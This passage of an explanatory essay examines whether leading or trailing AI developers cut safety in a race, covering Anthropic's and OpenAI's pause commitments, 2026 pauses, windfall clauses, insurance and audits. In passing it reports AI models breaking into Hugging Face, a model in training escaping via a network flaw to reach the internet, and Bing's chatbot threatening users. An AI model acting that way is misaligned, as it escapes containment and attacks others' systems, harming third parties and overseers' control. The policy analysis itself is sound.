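| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
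| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment in the first row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic needs six months to make a model safe and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. With a twelve-month lead, it would have to wait the full six months. With a four-month lead, it could resume after about two months if its rival kept going. A bigger lead therefore gives Anthropic more time for safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

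None of the three commitments requires a delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, but Anthropic has not promised to keep going in that case. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. Both the new sentence and the condition about a significant lead remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

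Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the rewrite. The old policy required Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause once it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that one had.

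The new policy has a similar problem. Since July, a model has counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If Anthropic has a clear lead and declares that it has crossed this threshold, it must delay unless it can already show it has contained the risk. METR estimated that progress had reached 1.9 times the earlier rate, close to a doubling, but Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed when it released Mythos 5.2.

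One of the people at Anthropic who pushed for the change defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same person accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A reader commenting on the post at LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that the old text was clearly unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

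OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to change its safeguards in response to a rival's system, whether OpenAI is ahead or behind. The framework classes a dangerous capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and as Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. If a rival develops or releases a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

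Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI published it. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival may not prevent a large cut in those safeguards. Suppose three developers each block 99% of attacks, and one drops to 50%. The other two could drop to 51% and still meet the requirement. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk would have to prevent this.

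A careless rival can also have some influence on OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, without an announcement. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By August, with the rewrite unfinished, OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached that level for cybersecurity.

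### The chatbot launches of 2023

Google had developed chatbots for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had been reluctant to offer them to the public. The next month, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. We would expect this caution from a leader with a lot to lose.

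By contrast, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had only a few percent of the market, and the company told investors that each percentage point of search advertising it gained would be worth $2 billion in revenue. It launched a chatbot in Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a New York Times journalist, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

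The New York Times had reported in January that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

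Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that a Google manager had overruled her own team's risk assessment, which had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. The manager said senior leaders had decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

These events support the prediction that a close rival makes a leader less careful. They are better evidence than a comparison between companies, because Google's approach to risk changed within months while its size and country stayed the same. But Google led in search and trailed in public chatbots, so it may have been defending a lead, catching up or both. Google also risked mainly embarrassment, and a developer might be more careful with a system that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

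### What the leaders held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in the second half of 2026.

| Month | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
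| By November | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it meets OpenAI's safety standards |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | No date given |

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

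OpenAI's pauses began after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI's early tests suggested it might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks with little human help.

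The engineering work needed to meet the new requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored model activity by an estimated 20%. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers could not proceed until their work met the new standard, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

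The September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the seven weeks that a typical record-holding model has stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A delay that long could have lost OpenAI a lead, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the August pause, which reduced the setback.

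OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes longer-lasting changes. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. They have not stopped them, since Gray Swan tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in December.

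OpenAI's restraint is hard to fit to the theory because it is unclear whether the company was ahead or behind. In June, its best public model was only 1.2 points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to keep going, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. But OpenAI already had Astra, so it may have believed it was ahead. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, which suggests he expected rivals to reach the same point later.

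### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic fits the idea of a cautious leader better. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he called for a slowdown in September because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and because the Hugging Face incident had shown that agents could be badly misaligned (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*).

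On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would itself slow down. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

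The delay alone probably won't erase Anthropic's lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps working at the same speed, the gap will shrink to about six weeks. Anthropic can also sell Fable 5.2, which it released three weeks before the announcement, and it is continuing smaller research projects. A developer with a new product at the top of the rankings can wait more easily than one that needs its next model to win back customers.

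When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will also try waiting 14 days before using the model to help build more powerful ones. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that this should give researchers time to examine the model. The wait slows research only a little if the new model is slightly better, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would speed up research by 10%, for example, Anthropic loses the equivalent of 1.4 days of work at its current pace. If it would double the speed, Anthropic loses 14 days of work. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is suddenly much better than the last, which is also when inspecting it matters most.

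Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If a model would double the speed of Anthropic's research, a 90-day wait would set the company back by 90 days of work at its current pace. If only one company adopted this rule, it could lose a lead of a few months.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's position creates conflicting pressures. He believes the leading company has the most influence over rivals' safety practices. For instance, he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. But he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

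Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can encourage rivals to match its safety standards without being in front. Amodei himself says the method works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting rivals to match them isn't worth a faster race. On this view, a leader that slows down for six weeks can still make the race more dangerous by staying in front.

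### What trailing developers did

Meta does not fit the prediction that trailing developers rush. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. But Meta was probably not far behind by then, since its Muse Wonder model was almost level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on office work.

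Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. Altman also committed OpenAI to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Musk's company, xAI, kept releasing models, going from Grok 4.5 in July to Grok 4.7 by December.

A developer's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of caution, because the developer may expect to benefit from the slowdown. Trailing developers can catch up if only the leaders slow down, but the leaders stay in front if everyone slows down by the same proportion. Musk's support and Zuckerberg's doubts could therefore both be self-interested, depending on which kind of slowdown each had in mind.

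The pace of releases doesn't clearly separate leaders from laggards either. While xAI moved from Grok 4.5 to 4.7, Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. In China, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by October. Developers choose their own version numbers, so two updates from one company may add less capability than one from another. Frequent releases also don't show that a company cut its testing, because it may have improved its methods or hired more testers.

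Chinese developers face different pressures from American ones. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A developer whose government holds this view may keep going whether it is ahead or behind. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Amodei is right, Anthropic can complete its delay and remain ahead of its Chinese rivals.

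The comparison also depends on what companies announce. OpenAI and Anthropic publicised their pauses, but a trailing developer may postpone a model without telling anyone. Outsiders can't easily check how much work a company really stopped.

### Why the leaders may have held back

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than its position in the race does. It paused in August after the Hugging Face break-in and in September after the escape through the network. OpenAI said in August that the break-in wasn't the only reason and that it was raising its standards as its models became more capable. Its position may still matter indirectly, because the most capable models are the most likely to escape.

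This explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well. Amodei said that the decision did not follow a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. However, Anthropic's models had breached outside systems earlier in the year, and the Hugging Face incident was one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown. He may have been trying to prevent another incident.

Existing regulation doesn't explain why the leaders acted when they did. California and the European Union have introduced rules for frontier AI, but these also apply to many trailing developers. President Trump rejected a slowdown, so Anthropic and OpenAI were not obeying a national order to pause.

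The prospect of future regulation may have influenced Anthropic. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. His proposals would let regulators block training or deployment they considered too dangerous. A leader has good reason to want such rules, because they would slow its rivals as well.

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing is another possible motive. The company filed its prospectus five weeks before announcing the delay, and Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the listing. A reputation for caution might reassure investors who worry about lawsuits or a disaster. But the delay is also a financial risk, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. If it wanted only to impress investors, a promise that didn't delay its next model would have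 been cheaper.

Some of the work that Anthropic calls safety also protects its lead. The company has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its models or research methods, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. These measures could stop criminals from misusing a powerful model and rivals from copying it, so Anthropic would have reason to take them even if it cared only about profit.

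OpenAI gained less of this kind of protection from its pauses. Cutting off a model's internet access during training mainly prevents it from attacking other people's systems, and this delayed OpenAI's research. Protecting its reputation and avoiding legal trouble could still have been worth the delay, so the pauses don't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of its commercial interests.

Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. Unlike the commitment in the company's policy, this condition doesn't mention Anthropic's lead. If a rival overtakes Anthropic before the work is finished, the company will have to choose between continuing the delay and trying to catch up.

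## What would weaken a trailing developer's reason to gamble?

A trailing developer has less reason to cut safety if it would keep something valuable after losing the race, or if it would have to pay for the damage it caused. Outsiders could also stop it from taking the risk, as lenders sometimes stop a company in debt. In the models, changing what rivals know about each other, or how far apart they are, can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Legislators have so far relied mainly on disclosure and audits, and the strictest duties apply only to large companies.

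### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, the developer that wins gives a share of its very large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In the model by Bova and colleagues, it also makes the race safer.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.9 (the same as a consolation prize of 10 out of 100), and each team values a donated pound as much as 50p of its own. The leader becomes completely safe if the winner has promised to donate at least 87.5% of the prize. The table shows the effect of that promise, on a scale where 100 is the full value of winning without a disaster.

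| | No clause | Winner donates 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 22% | 100% |
| Leader's expected reward | 22 | 56 |
| Second team's expected reward | 2 | 45 |

The leader gives most of the prize to causes the second team values, though the team itself receives no money. In exchange, the leader no longer risks losing everything in a disaster.

That last assumption is a weakness. In this example, the leader would refuse to sign if it valued a donated pound at less than about 18p. If the teams cared only about their own profits, the clause would have no effect on safety, however much the winner gave away.

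Developers may also sign a clause before they know who will lead. Bova and colleagues give an example with two teams in which the chance of disaster is 23% without a clause. Both teams gain from promising the entire prize to good causes if they value a donated pound at 60p or more. This threshold is lower in more dangerous races. It is about 3p in the earlier example of five weak teams with a 91% chance of disaster.

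Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects those who sign first, but it also lets a single developer block the agreement. Enforcement is even harder, because a company that won might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues find that developers rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, but this applies before anyone has built the AI. After building it safely, the winner would be better off keeping the money.

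A windfall clause also does little to discourage gambles that endanger nobody else. If a laggard tries an unusual line of research and it fails, the laggard loses the race but still benefits from the winner's donations. The clause discourages only gambles that could cause a disaster and wipe out those donations.

### Making developers pay for the damage

Legal liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a start-up with assets of £1 billion can earn an extra £50 million by skipping a month of testing, but doing so adds a one-percentage-point chance of an accident that would cause £20 billion of damage. The expected damage is £200 million, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is £10 million and they skip the testing. A company with assets of £100 billion would have to pay for all the damage, so it would do the testing. If the start-up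 were about to run out of money, its owners would have almost nothing to lose, and higher damages would not deter them.

Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the risk before an accident happens. If the start-up must insure against the full £20 billion and the insurer notices the missing tests, the premium rises by about £200 million, which makes skipping the tests unprofitable. Insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could never pay such damages has no reason to insure against them.

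Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Trout was unsure about Anthropic, which now has far more than $20 billion in cash. The developers that couldn't pay are now mainly smaller ones, many of which are behind.

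Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets was not the main problem. For many start-ups, falling behind is a more obvious threat than a rare accident, so they spend on speed. Trout draws on Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which companies take too little care when they are more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. An insurance premium that reflects only expected damage does not change the advantage of getting ahead.

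But besides charging premiums, insurers can refuse cover, insist on particular tests or pay for safety research, and they don't mind which of their customers wins the race. Trout expects them to enforce a minimum standard of safety, not an ideal one. Existing policies almost certainly exclude many of the worst losses, such as those from failures of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore recommends a compulsory scheme for catastrophic accidents only, run by one specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly.

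The cost of insurance could make a weak company more desperate. If the start-up in the example has a 1% chance of a £20 billion accident each year even with full testing, its premium will be about £200 million a year, a fifth of its assets. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps companies in financial distress. Trout disagrees, partly because insurance turns a large, uncertain loss into a regular cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. Insurers would also have to price catastrophes that have never happened, and no insurer could cover human extinction.

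### Giving outsiders a veto

The American states that regulate frontier AI have given outsiders much weaker powers than covenants give a bank.

Illinois passed the strictest of these laws, SB 315, in July 2026, after California and New York passed theirs in late 2025. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year to check that they follow it, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The Illinois attorney general can take developers to court, but a developer doesn't need an auditor's approval to release a model.

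TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors also have less reason to be strict than lenders do. A bank loses its own money if a borrower's gamble fails, while an auditor who criticises a developer may lose a customer.

Trailing developers can avoid the strictest duties if they use less computing power or have less revenue. All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. In Illinois, audits and safety frameworks are compulsory only for developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a struggling AI division of Meta would still be covered, but an independent start-up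 might be exempt.

A company can be exempt even when it leads in capability. When Anthropic took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2024, its revenue for the previous year was less than a tenth of the Illinois limit. Its 2024 revenue was also below the limit, so the Illinois rule would not have required an audit in 2025 either.

The computing threshold has a similar gap. Suppose a leader trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a year later better methods achieve the same result with a third as many. A follower could then match the model without crossing the threshold. But developers are using more computing power over time. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

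The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more trailing developers. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The state laws also cover foreign developers whose models are available to state residents, although states may find these laws hard to enforce abroad.

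Legislators have a reason to exempt small companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but 10% from one that earns $50 million. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better, but regulators would have to test a model before they knew whether the law applied to it.

A licensing requirement would come closer to a lender's veto. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training or deployment would work this way if it also covered trailing developers. But regulators would have to judge the danger in advance, and a mistaken refusal could leave a careful developer further behind.

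Cloud providers could also set safety conditions for the developers that rent their computers. But a provider is paid even if a customer's model harms the public, and it may compete with that customer, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic. Investors in a single start-up are shareholders, so they may welcome a gamble. An investor with equal stakes in every major developer would have more reason to object, because it would gain little if one developer beat another and would lose all its stakes in a disaster that ruined them all.

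Audits may make developers safer without slowing them down. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The signatories include xAI, which had a failing grade for safety, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Suppose audits led every company in Gan's model to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies would also raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%. The companies in the model are identical, so it can't show whether a laggard would offset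 the effect of audits more than a leader would.

### Changing what rivals know

Publishing each developer's capabilities could discourage a developer far behind the leader but spur on one close behind, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the weightlifting results, athletes likewise took more risk when the next place up was within reach and less when they were far down the ranking. But a weightlifter's failed attempt harms nobody else, so this evidence on how people respond to rank doesn't show whether they would endanger others.

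Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to disclose capabilities even when the race is close: disclosure leaves a firm less time to build a secret lead. Disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because their model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race, however soon they see each other's progress.

Developers could instead disclose their capabilities to regulators but not to rivals. In Illinois, state officials will receive full audit reports while the public sees redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Officials could then learn of a dangerous internal model without alerting a close competitor. But two developers that had agreed to slow down would still need to check on each other or trust an inspector to do it.

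Evidence about the leader's safety is less likely to push a trailing developer to gamble than evidence about the leader's capability. In Tan's model, a developer that believes its rival is careless has an extra reason to deploy first. Independent proof that the leader's safeguards work would weaken that motive without revealing how to build a better AI system.

### Widening or closing the gap

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead gives the leading developer more room for safety. This is an argument for protecting a careful developer's lead, for instance by preventing rivals from stealing its AI models.

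Fudenberg and Koh's model can imply the opposite. The follower always races, so a leader that slows down loses its lead gradually, and the larger the lead, the longer both firms take to settle at the safe pace. Under their profit formula, with the values used earlier (a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard above the safety threshold), a leader on the threshold facing a hazard of 12% a year waits only if its lead is less than about three months of progress at racing speed. If the hazard is 20%, it waits with a lead of up to about 16 months. If the hazard is above 30%, it waits with a lead of any size.

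The models produce different results because the leader's payoff differs between them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner gets the same prize however narrowly it wins, so a leader can use up its lead on safety without reducing its prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend on the size of the lead throughout. AI companies' revenue resembles the second case, while a race to a decisive breakthrough would resemble the first.

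A wider lead may also make the trailing developer give up, as in many patent-race models, or gamble because it has nothing left to lose. In the bell-curve example, a small consolation prize was enough to prevent the gamble, so widening a lead is much safer if the losers can still expect some reward.

Closing the gap completely could also remove the reason to race. Gan considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its own research added to. The companies would therefore slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

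### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading developers want safety rules partly to hold back their competitors. OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the industry's calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both accept that the companies are genuinely concerned about safety.

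The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. Chip restrictions hold back Chinese rivals and place no requirements on the American leaders. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, even though its heaviest duties apply only to large developers. The law is a poor way to keep out start-ups, though the two companies may still benefit because they can afford an audit more easily than a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

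An agreement to slow down equally keeps the leader in front, which gives trailing developers a reason to cheat. Competitors that coordinate may also break competition law. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them from competition law would be harmless.

Von Thun wants public authorities, not the companies, to decide what counts as safe. He also supports competition rules and requirements for AI products to work together, so that customers can change supplier more easily. Easier switching would make a leader's position less secure, and judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader might then take less care. But it would also give a trailing developer a better chance of winning customers without gambling.
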